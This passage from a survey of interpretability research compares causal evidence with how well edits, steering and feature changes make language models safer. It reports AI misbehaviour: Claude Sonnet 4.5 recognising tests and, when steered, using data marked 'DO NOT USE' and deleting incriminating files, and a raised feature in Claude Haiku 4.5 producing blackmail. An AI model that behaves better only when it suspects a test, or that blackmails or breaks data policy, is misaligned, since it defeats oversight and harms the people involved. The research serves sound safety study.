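Park and colleagues, whose experiments on LlavaGuard and Qwen3.5 found a selective edit in one model and none in the other, make a more concrete proposal. They want safety evaluations to include a "controllability profile" that reports four things separately:

- whether a classifier can detect the harmful state inside the model
- whether the signal depends on the image and text together
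- whether edits change the signal
- whether the same edits leave harmless inputs alone

They don't combine these into one score, because the disagreements are informative. In Qwen3.5, for example, a classifier detected the harmful state well, but removing the image barely changed its reading, so the signal depended little on the combination of image and text that made the input harmful.

The profile also includes curves that show what happens as an edit gets larger. In LlavaGuard, the selective edit worked only when it clamped four to eight features. Clamping just one, or many more, ruined the readings on harmless inputs. A developer who had tried only the smallest or the largest edit would have concluded that no selective edit existed. In Qwen3.5, deleting a few features reduced the signal, but deleting more brought it back.

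The edit changed what LlavaGuard wrote much less than it changed the signal. Park and colleagues tested 200 image-text pairs in which the image and the text were each harmless alone but together led to unsafe answers. The edit reduced the number of unsafe answers from 191 to 184 according to one AI judge, and from 182 to 167 according to another. The edit used during writing was weaker than the one in the signal tests, and the model may have compensated for it in later computation. A safeguard should be judged by how much it reduces unsafe answers, and by that measure the edit is a poor one by itself.

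A profile applies only to the model, layer, features and type of edit that the researchers tested. The failure in Qwen3.5 therefore doesn't prove that the model can't be controlled, since the team used one SAE at one layer. It would still be a reason for a developer not to rely on those edits.

### Features for recognising a test

Anthropic's work on models recognising tests shows how much the choice of target depends on the developer's purpose, even more clearly than the refusal experiment on Qwen3-4B does. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in scenarios designed to tempt it to misbehave. The model behaved very well, but it often said that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic wanted to know how much of the good behaviour depended on that suspicion.

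Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report released with the model, compares an early version of the model with the final one. Several features related to fake or fictional content were much more active in the final version on the misbehaviour tests. The researchers selected four of these features and six related ones, and made four more directions from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered against each of the 14 directions to make the model treat the scenario as real.

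| Test | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest rate of misaligned actions when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the invented scenarios meant to tempt the model, steering against any of the directions made it mention tests less often, but most directions either raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1–5% or did not raise it. Steering ten random features equally hard produced no misaligned actions. In a separate set of longer simulated interactions, when the model's "fake or suspicious content" feature was inhibited, it used private data labelled "DO NOT USE" and wrote that this violated the policy.

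Google DeepMind treats this as a good example of pragmatic interpretability, and concludes that the tests had been measuring test recognition instead of alignment. Anthropic's results support a weaker conclusion. Inhibition had no effect on the financial-crimes test, and even the worst result on the invented temptations was below the rate of about 11% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains part of the model's improvement and that the rest is genuine. The 8–9% is the highest result from 14 directions, in scenarios that Anthropic wrote to be tempting, at steering strengths that the researchers had adjusted to produce visible effects, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

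The problem persisted in later models. Anthropic ran inhibition experiments again for the Claude Opus 4.5 system card. It reports that mentions of being tested are significantly more frequent in the more recent Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and that tests and real use seem largely distinguishable in the model's internal representations. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

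These features are useful targets for measuring how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, but they would be bad targets for making the deployed model safer, because inhibiting them made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions. The "fake or suspicious content" feature also responds to false statements and made-up terms, and promotes words such as "fraud", so a deployed assistant probably needs it to recognise things like forged invoices. Anthropic's own remedy for the model's suspicion of tests is to make the tests more realistic.

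The two purposes also call for different kinds of specificity. In a test, it matters little if the edit makes the model clumsy, and Anthropic discarded garbled answers. But the edit must not cause misbehaviour in some other way, because the researchers would then be measuring a problem they had created. The random features make it unlikely that any strong edit would have had the same effect. Anthropic can't rule out, however, that some of the 14 directions also carry information about ethical behaviour, though it considers this unlikely. In one case where the steered model deleted incriminating files, Anthropic suggests that the edit may simply have damaged its reasoning. The features' activity also predicted misbehaviour only weakly in an earlier version of the model without steering. The experiment therefore measures what Anthropic intended only if steering caused misbehaviour by making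 the model take the scenario as real, which is itself a causal claim.

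## The case for settling the causal claim first

Anthropic's steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not fully establish that the model misbehaved because it took the scenario to be real. Some researchers think such gaps are common in interpretability and that a developer should work out exactly what a causal finding establishes before building a safety measure on it.

### Pearl's three levels

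Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's internals by the three levels of Judea Pearl's ladder. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. Their example is refusal:

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | A classifier can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
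| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

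Steering and ablation experiments usually report an average over many prompts, which can hide opposite effects on individual prompts. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 jailbreak prompts before an edit and 70 after it. The edit may have added 20 refusals and removed none, or it may have added 35 and removed 15, leaving the model newly vulnerable to those 15 prompts.

Some counterfactual questions are easier to answer for language models than in medicine, because a developer can run the same prompt with and without an edit to the model, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. A claim such as "the model refused because of this feature" is harder to test, because other components may produce the refusal when the feature is removed. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers then need to specify what they are holding fixed.

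### Estimands and identifiability

An *estimand* is a quantity whose exact value would answer a research question. A probe's accuracy and the change in refusals after an edit are different estimands, even if two papers describe both with the phrase "represents refusal". An estimand is *identifiable* if the available evidence and assumptions are consistent with only one value.

The evidence often fits several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method cannot learn which feature represents which concept. A successful steering experiment identifies a direction that can control a behaviour, but it does not establish whether the model itself uses that direction to compute the behaviour, or whether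 the direction mixes several concepts.

The estimand also depends on the test conditions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the result of an intervention experiment as

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is an input drawn from a stated distribution, I is an intervention drawn from another, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. Changing either distribution changes the claim. An explanation may hold up when researchers swap a tenth of the internal variables it describes and fail when they swap half.

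Asiaee also gives bounds on the sampling error. To estimate θ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the simplest bound requires 738 runs (ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), rounded up). The researcher has to fix that number in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good invalidates the bound. Even a precise estimate applies only to the stated distribution, and jailbreak prompts aren't drawn from it.

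### How often claims outrun the evidence

In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of 186 claims allowed a stronger reading than their evidence supported. They judged what a paper claimed partly from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely. The result is therefore better evidence of unclear language than of false findings.

In *Position*, a separate paper despite the shared title, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experimental result would establish the causal claim. For activation patching, one such condition is that the patch does not switch on a parallel pathway that is normally inactive.

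None of the ten papers had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers, including Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet, used a good score on some measure to support a causal claim without explaining why the score would establish it. Three more did this in part, and the other two were critiques of existing methods.

The audit is small, and one person coded papers that Lin and Liu had picked themselves. A follow-up with two coders covered 30 papers but used only abstracts and basic details such as titles. Its finding that none had a dedicated section means little, because abstracts don't have sections. The coders also often disagreed about what counts as disclosing an assumption.

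The history of SAEs provides a better argument for disclosure. Lin and Liu argue that early work treated SAE features as the model's own basic units without stating this as an assumption. Leask and colleagues later found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions. For each assumption, authors would also say what would count against it and how the conclusions would change if it failed.

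### Whether a method that works needs a guarantee

Joshi and colleagues raise an objection to their own view, which is that interpretability methods have worked without anyone having to prove that they found the model's own variables. Steering can induce refusals, probes can predict whether statements are true, and concepts extracted from a model have helped chess grandmasters improve.

They answer that such successes may not generalise. Edited facts can revert when someone rephrases the question, and probes can fail on unfamiliar data. This may not matter for exploratory research, but before a safety-critical deployment a developer needs to know why a method works and when it will stop working. With an identifiability result, the developer knows which assumption to check. They also object to Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach, arguing that success on a proxy task is informative only if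 it rules out internal explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but failure on the real goal.

This answer is only partly convincing. A developer could test an edit on paraphrases and see whether the behaviour reverts, without any theory of identifiability. The argument is stronger for conditions that nobody can test in advance, such as jailbreaks that don't exist yet.

Joshi and colleagues also concede that counterfactual guarantees are very hard to obtain and that some tasks need less than others. Steering may only require finding the group of dimensions that contains a concept, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires finding the individual element. A developer who wants to reduce a behaviour may therefore not have to settle every causal question first.

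### The dispute over dormant pathways

A developer who edits a feature to change a model's behaviour has reason to ask whether the edit acts on the process that normally produces that behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can produce the expected output through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

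The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value changes with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Only the third both changes with the input and affects the output.

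Suppose the model's hidden values are (1, 0, 1) on the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on the input 5, and a researcher patches information from the second run into the first. Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction that weights the first two values equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both patches produce the output the model gives for 5, but the second does so by changing the second hidden value, which is zero on every real input.

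Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, the model predicts "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model act as if the two names had swapped places. They then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference is gone on average.

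| Where they patched | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one multilayer perceptron | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after the same layer | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the perceptron, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the learned direction had activated a dormant pathway. They consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation. They recommend searching in bottlenecks like the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

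Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects correct answers. They applied it to the tiny network's third value, which both sides agree carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the original effect. The perceptron direction changed GPT-2's answer in just 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They would regard a well-supported case as "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

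Wu and colleagues are right that this test cannot settle the matter by itself, but Makelov and colleagues had other evidence. Patching the whole perceptron activation did not help, and they found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers. They admit that their conclusion depends on treating components such as perceptrons as meaningful units. In the tiny network, a change of coordinates makes the "illusory" direction look like the one that carries the signal.

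Later work tests the idea more directly. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but affects behaviour under an intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in pretrained language models so that they knew which interventions depended on the pathways. On a task about gender, the planted pathways dominated 81–100% of DAS's successes when the pathways were visible in the activity of individual units. This shows that a trained search such as DAS will exploit hidden pathways if they exist, but not how common they are in ordinary models.

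An edit that uses a dormant pathway can be acceptable. Makelov and colleagues accept that someone editing a fact may legitimately change how the model works. They say the mistake is to infer from the edit's success that the model had stored the fact at that location.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than the entire residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen by proving that, when the output is treated as a linear function of changes in the state, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole.

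Let Δ be the change in the state between two inputs, and let w measure how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. Patching the whole state changes the output by w·Δ, while patching along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). With invented numbers Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 5.5), the effects are:

| What the researcher patches | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Whole state | 1 |
| Direction (0.6, 0.8) | 5 × 0.6 = 3 |
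| Remaining direction (0.8, −0.6) | −2.5 × 0.8 = −2 |

The part scores 3 only because the rest contributes −2. The two inputs do not differ along the second coordinate, but patching along (0.6, 0.8) moves the state by 0.48 along it, and the output is very sensitive to that coordinate. Patching the rest as well cancels this movement. A larger effect therefore does not show that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

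Tanyel and Ayvaz tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews. Replacing the model's whole final state moved its answer exactly as far as switching the review did, while intervening on a direction trained with DAS moved it about three times as far.

To find out where the excess came from, they changed only the training objective. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a direction for making the desired answer more likely. Across fourteen models, directions trained this way exceeded the whole-state effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction clearly could exceed it. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3 times the whole-state effect. When they started from the same directions but trained them to match the effect of switching the input, the median distance from that target was 3%. Most of the excess therefore came from the objective.

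Inside the network, a single site usually produces only part of the total effect. In six smaller models, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Training DAS to match the total effect still overshot the whole-state effect, but training it to match the whole-state effect at the same site came close. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

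Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check in three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the training objective chose.
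3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect at the site, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with the model's attention frozen at its unpatched pattern. At the verb of the film review, for example, patching the learned direction at one middle layer produced 0.86 of the total effect, while patching the whole state produced 0.10. With attention frozen, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09, so most of its effect had come from changing what the model attended to.

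The check measures the size of an effect, so it cannot establish that a direction is the right one. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, patching along the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, so that direction would pass the check.

The results also come from patching, and Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that their numbers do not carry over to steering or ablation. A direction computed as a difference between average activations should be less prone to inflation, because it was not trained to have a large effect. An edit trained to remove a behaviour is a greater worry. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest that it might stop the behaviour by an unrelated route and leave the pathway that normally produces it intact. Nobody has yet tested this with their method.

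### What patching one site at a time can miss

A measurement of one component may stop being accurate when another component changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) considers a component A that feeds a component B. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes its value from the new A. When the researcher patches B, A keeps its normal value. Neither experiment shows what happens when A has changed and B has a value other than the one it would compute from A, but a developer who edits both components can create that state.

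Suppose A and B have values a and b, both normally 0, and B copies A. One hypothesis is that the output equals b, and another is that it equals b + a(b − a). The extra term is zero if a developer patches only A, because b then equals a, and also if they patch only B, because a stays at 0. But if they set a to 1 and hold b at 0, the output is 0 under the first hypothesis and −1 under the second.

Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single-site patching can miss when the connections between components are linear. A cubic formula in two variables has ten coefficients, and single-site patching leaves three of the ten dimensions (30%) untested. With five sites, the untested share is 71.4%. In 185 runs on real models (GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models), single-site patching could detect every cubic interaction to some degree. But in 171 of those runs, patching both sites together made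 the interaction predicted from the connection over ten times more visible. These figures describe what an experiment could detect, and don't show that the models contain such interactions.

To measure an interaction directly, they compare four runs. If Y(u, v) is the output when A has the replacement value u and B has the replacement value v, and 0 stands for a component's normal value, then

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

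T is zero when B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. Single-site patching generally supplies neither Y(u, v) nor Y(u, 0), so the test needs two extra runs for each pair of values.

They applied it to the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose between the names Mary and John. Certain attention heads reduce attention to the repeated name, and later heads, called Name Movers, copy the other name to the output. Changing the earlier heads changed a Name Mover's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. Individual states could differ more, and the largest departure in a typical run was 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes, though numerical noise prevented a comparison with unrelated heads. The researchers fixed the Name Mover's output themselves, so the test doesn't show whether the earlier heads change what it would normally output.

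Kadu and colleagues also tried to predict the missing results by fitting a cubic formula to the single-site data. Its median error was 7.45 logits (the units of the model's raw output scores), whereas assuming no interaction gave an error of 0.010. A developer who plans to change two features together would do better to run the missing combinations than to extrapolate from separate tests.

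## Whether causal evidence predicts which interventions will work

A developer with causal results for many layers or features still has to choose which one to change. The results would be enough to make that choice if the part with the largest measured effect were also the best one to edit. Researchers first tested this by editing facts that models recall, because it is easy to check whether an edit has changed a model's answer.

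### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the place where a model recalls a fact, and ROME, a method for editing the weights at that place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
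2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token position restore the saved outputs of the multilayer perceptrons in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Record how far the probability recovers, then do the same for every other position and group of layers.

The tracing effect is the recovery in the third step:

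p(Seattle | noisy subject, restored activations) − p(Seattle | noisy subject)

Averaged over many facts, the effect was largest in the perceptrons of early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject (here, the end of "Needle"), so Meng and colleagues edited there.

ROME treats one matrix W in a perceptron as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key is the vector that reaches the matrix when the model processes the subject, and the value is what the matrix writes in response. *Scalpel and Brush*, a 2026 paper on weight editing by an AI agent, describes the edit as a rank-one addition to a single matrix:

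W′ = W + u·vᵀ

For an input h, the new output is Wh + (v·h)u, so the edit adds u in proportion to how well h matches v. If v = (1, 0), the edit adds all of u for a subject with h = (1, 0) and none for a subject with h = (0, 1). ROME uses statistics about other subjects to limit the effect on them, and optimises the edit so that the model gives the new answer, such as "Sweden" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can replace thousands of facts at once.

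### Testing the link fact by fact

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only on averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts it already completed correctly. For each fact, they tried to install a false answer by applying ROME at nine different layers, including layer 6, its default in this model.

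Their main measure was the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves:

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%.

Tracing effects peaked at different layers for different facts. Many peaked at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range of layers 4–9 that ROME and MEMIT edit. Yet ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6 was 99%. Across facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained:

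| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once a developer knows which layer the edit is in, the tracing result adds a tenth of a percentage point.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which limits what these figures can show. Most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, and there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. But the high scores undermine the practical case for tracing, since a developer could have ignored it and still edited successfully at almost any layer. The results were also similar with a second model, a second dataset, a different localisation method, and measures of whether the edit carried over to paraphrases or affected similar subjects.

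Perhaps tracing would predict a different kind of edit. Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, each closer in some way to what tracing does:

| Task | What the edit should do |
|---|---|
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make the model give the true answer although the subject is noisy |

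They carried out each task with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain than in the first experiment, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when fine-tuning was used for fact forcing, a task that has little practical use and copies the noisy input of the tracing experiment. Tracing was almost no help with fact erasure, the task closest to what a developer wants when removing an unwanted behaviour.

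### Restoring information and overwriting it

A simplified example shows how causal tracing can fail to predict which edits will work. Suppose three layers add 1, 4 and 1 to a model's preference for "Seattle" over "Boston", for a total of 6. Restoring the second layer in a noisy run recovers 4 of the 6, so tracing identifies that layer as the largest contributor. A developer who wants the answer "Boston" has to push the total below zero, and can do so by subtracting 10 at any of the three layers. Whether an edit works depends on how far the developer can change a layer's contribution, which tracing does not measure.

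Hase and colleagues propose much the same explanation for GPT-J: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a model. They still see value in tracing because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

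The same mismatch appears in steering. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) used a fixed vector to correct four models' answers about facts that change over time. The vector worked at least as well at an early layer, where patching had almost no effect, as at the layer where patching worked best. In the Mistral model, it corrected 45.1% of new cases at the early layer and 32.4% at the other. Across layers, the rank correlation between patching effects and steering success ranged from −0.67 to −0.98 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). Steering worked better where the change needed to correct the answer had nearly the same direction in every case. A fixed vector needs that consistency, but patching doesn't because it supplies a new activation for each case.

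Tracing results sometimes guide editing better when they are averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Across groups of layers, the rank correlation between tracing and editing results was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. The LLaDA result is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who were predicting success for individual facts. Tracing can therefore lead a developer to a good region of a model to edit, but the developer can confirm this only by trying edits elsewhere.

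Where tracing helps, the gain may be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers of Google's Gemma 3. On fine-grained tests, tracing raised the score for how well edits generalise from 70.9% to 75.0%, but lowered the score for how well they leave other things unchanged from 19.8% to 17.4%. The two choices differed by less than half a point on the three broader measures.

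*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tried to predict when localised fine-tuning would work. It used human corrections of AI agents to fine-tune either all of a model's layers or only those that causal tests had identified. In a Qwen model, fine-tuning only the identified layers meant training 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. The results varied across five model families. Two rules for when localised fine-tuning would work, both written down in advance, failed when applied to new families.

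### Toxic replies from GPT2-XL

Results from editing facts may be a poor guide to unwanted behaviour, which rarely comes down to one answer about one subject. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, applied tracing and MEMIT to toxic text. They collected about 1,298 harmless-looking prompts that often led GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, to write something toxic. These prompts have no "subject" as a fact does, so the team added noise to the phrase that a toxicity classifier rated most toxic. Tracing pointed to the first six layers.

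The team then edited either those layers or random ones. The edits taught the model to begin with the first word of a harmless continuation or to give a standard refusal. To measure damage, the team used perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. These are the results for edits to several layers at once:

| Layers edited | New response | Toxic replies | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
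| None | – | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Random | Harmless word | 45.8% | 129.0 |
| Chosen by tracing | Harmless word | 57.4% | 98.9 |
| Random | Standard refusal | 28.6% | 106.1 |
| Chosen by tracing | Standard refusal | 53.4% | 105.6 |

Editing random layers reduced toxicity more than editing the layers chosen by tracing, with both the harmless word and the refusal. Das and colleagues argue that tracing still balances toxicity and quality better. The perplexity figures support this for the harmless word but not for the refusal, where random edits did almost no extra damage and prevented far more toxic replies. However, the team also saw garbled text after random edits, and an AI judge rated the text as more coherent after edits to the traced layers. Garbled text is seldom toxic, so a toxicity score can make a destructive edit look good.

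Tracing was more useful for deletion, which makes the first toxic word less likely without specifying a replacement. On 100 prompts, deleting at the layers chosen by tracing left 22.3% of replies toxic with a perplexity of 102.4, compared with 19.4% and 125.9 for random early layers. A developer might well accept three more toxic replies in a hundred for more fluent text. But the team tested the edits only on the prompts it had selected, so it isn't clear that either version would work on others.

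### What a successful edit proves about location

Researchers also reason in the opposite direction, taking an edit's success as evidence that the behaviour is located where they made the edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. An earlier method trains a probe on each head to tell truthful answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and steers them along the average difference between the two kinds of answer.

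With that form of steering, the selected heads did far better than random sets of 16, which often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would take this as good evidence that the selected heads are special. Wang and Veitch then replaced the average difference with an edit trained to make the model as truthful as possible while keeping its answers informative. At the selected heads, this edit worked about as well as fine-tuning every layer's attention output, but it was often just as effective at the random heads.

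Sixteen heads might be enough for an optimiser to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch repeated the test on 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of them matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If several unrelated heads can each make a model truthful, success at one of them can't show that truthfulness is located there.

The comparison with random heads was misleading at first because the steering method was weak. It favoured heads with accurate probes, since the probe and the steering vector came from the same data. A control that uses random locations or directions can therefore show that a *particular* edit depends on the choice of target, but not whether a better edit would work elsewhere. This is partly good news for developers, who have more places to intervene, but it also means that the success of a trained edit is only weak evidence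 that the edit acted on whatever normally produces the behaviour.

A successful edit may not reveal what a direction represents. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four tasks, one of them writing in a negative tone, depending on how strongly it is added. He also trained two vectors that steer towards their own tasks when used separately but towards an unrelated third task when added together. He had to search for these vectors, so they don't show that ordinary steering vectors behave this way. But they rule out any general guarantee that a vector tested at one strength will have the same kind of effect at another, or that two tested interventions will combine as expected.

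### Choosing between similar features

Developers who work with features often have to choose among several with similar labels. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, describes two "green" features, only one of which affects the model's answer about grass. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested whether a feature's connections to later features can predict which one will affect the model's behaviour.

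They ranked these connections by a measure that combines the weights between two features with how often they are active together. The green feature that affects the answer about grass leads to features for naming colours in several languages and to one that makes the model say "green", whereas the other green feature feeds into colour codes. In another group, three features seemed like possible explanations for why a model says that a sapphire is blue. Their connections suggested that one concerned naming the colour blue, one the red-green-blue colour system, and one colour in general. Only inhibiting the first feature changed the model's answer.

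To see whether this worked more widely, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, inhibiting exactly one feature changed the model's output on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one, and scored its answer as

(position of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random ranking averages 0.5.

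| Information given to Opus 4.7 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that most activate the feature | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words the feature promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a score of 0.457 would put the correct feature at position 2.8 on average, barely better than the 3.0 expected by chance. With all the information, it would be at position 2.4. The connections clearly helped more than the list of promoted words, but a developer who inhibited the top-ranked feature would still often choose the wrong one. The sample of ten groups is also small, and the team presents the work as preliminary.

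Goel and colleagues applied the method to "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a blackmail scenario like the one in Anthropic's work on emotion directions. Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several features looked relevant, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Raising that feature made the model blackmail, while raising the others had no effect. This result helps a developer decide which feature to monitor, but it doesn't establish that lowering the same feature would prevent blackmail in a model already inclined to it.

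### Features that predict a behaviour but do not control it

Evidence that a feature merely predicts a behaviour is a much weaker guide to which interventions will work than evidence that it causes the behaviour. In *Lagged Coupling* (2026), Xun compared reading and steering in six Pythia models, which range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using eight versions of each from different points in training. On four kinds of task, Xun trained a probe to read the variable that should determine the answer, then steered the model along the direction the probe had found.

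The probes were almost perfect from the earliest version onwards, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Steering along the same direction was no different from steering along random ones in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and version. It made the answers worse in four early versions and better in only one, and with 48 comparisons at this threshold, about two would differ by chance.

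Steering still failed late in training, when the largest model's own answers reflected the variable well. These models may therefore have used the information, but not along the direction that the probe read. Xun tested only the simplest kind of steering, which adds one direction at one place, and a trained edit might have succeeded. A replication on another family of models found a similar but weaker result.

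In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that could be used to correct two small Gemma 3 models' wrong answers on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Classifiers built on the features predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.7. The team excluded features that mostly tracked question format or answer order, then selected 55 of the rest and changed them one at a time.

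When the team edited the selected features in the question or the answer options, 0.189% of the initially wrong answers became correct, compared with 0.058% for random features. That is about three times the random rate, but still too low to be of practical use for correcting errors. Over about 41,000 edits, the selected features turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. The team both raised and lowered each feature, so it wouldn't expect every edit to help. But the direction of the effect also wasn't stable when the same question appeared in a different format, so a developer couldn't simply keep the edits that helped.

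Features with a larger effect on the model's preferences were no better at correcting its answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared their own features with those from an existing method they had adapted for finding features linked to hallucination. At the last token of the prompt, the adapted method's features changed the gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong one by an average of 1.76 logits, compared with 0.15 for the team's own. They corrected answers no better than the team's features did, and 95.5% of them had failed the team's check for features that track format and similar artefacts.

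### Judging a feature by what it writes

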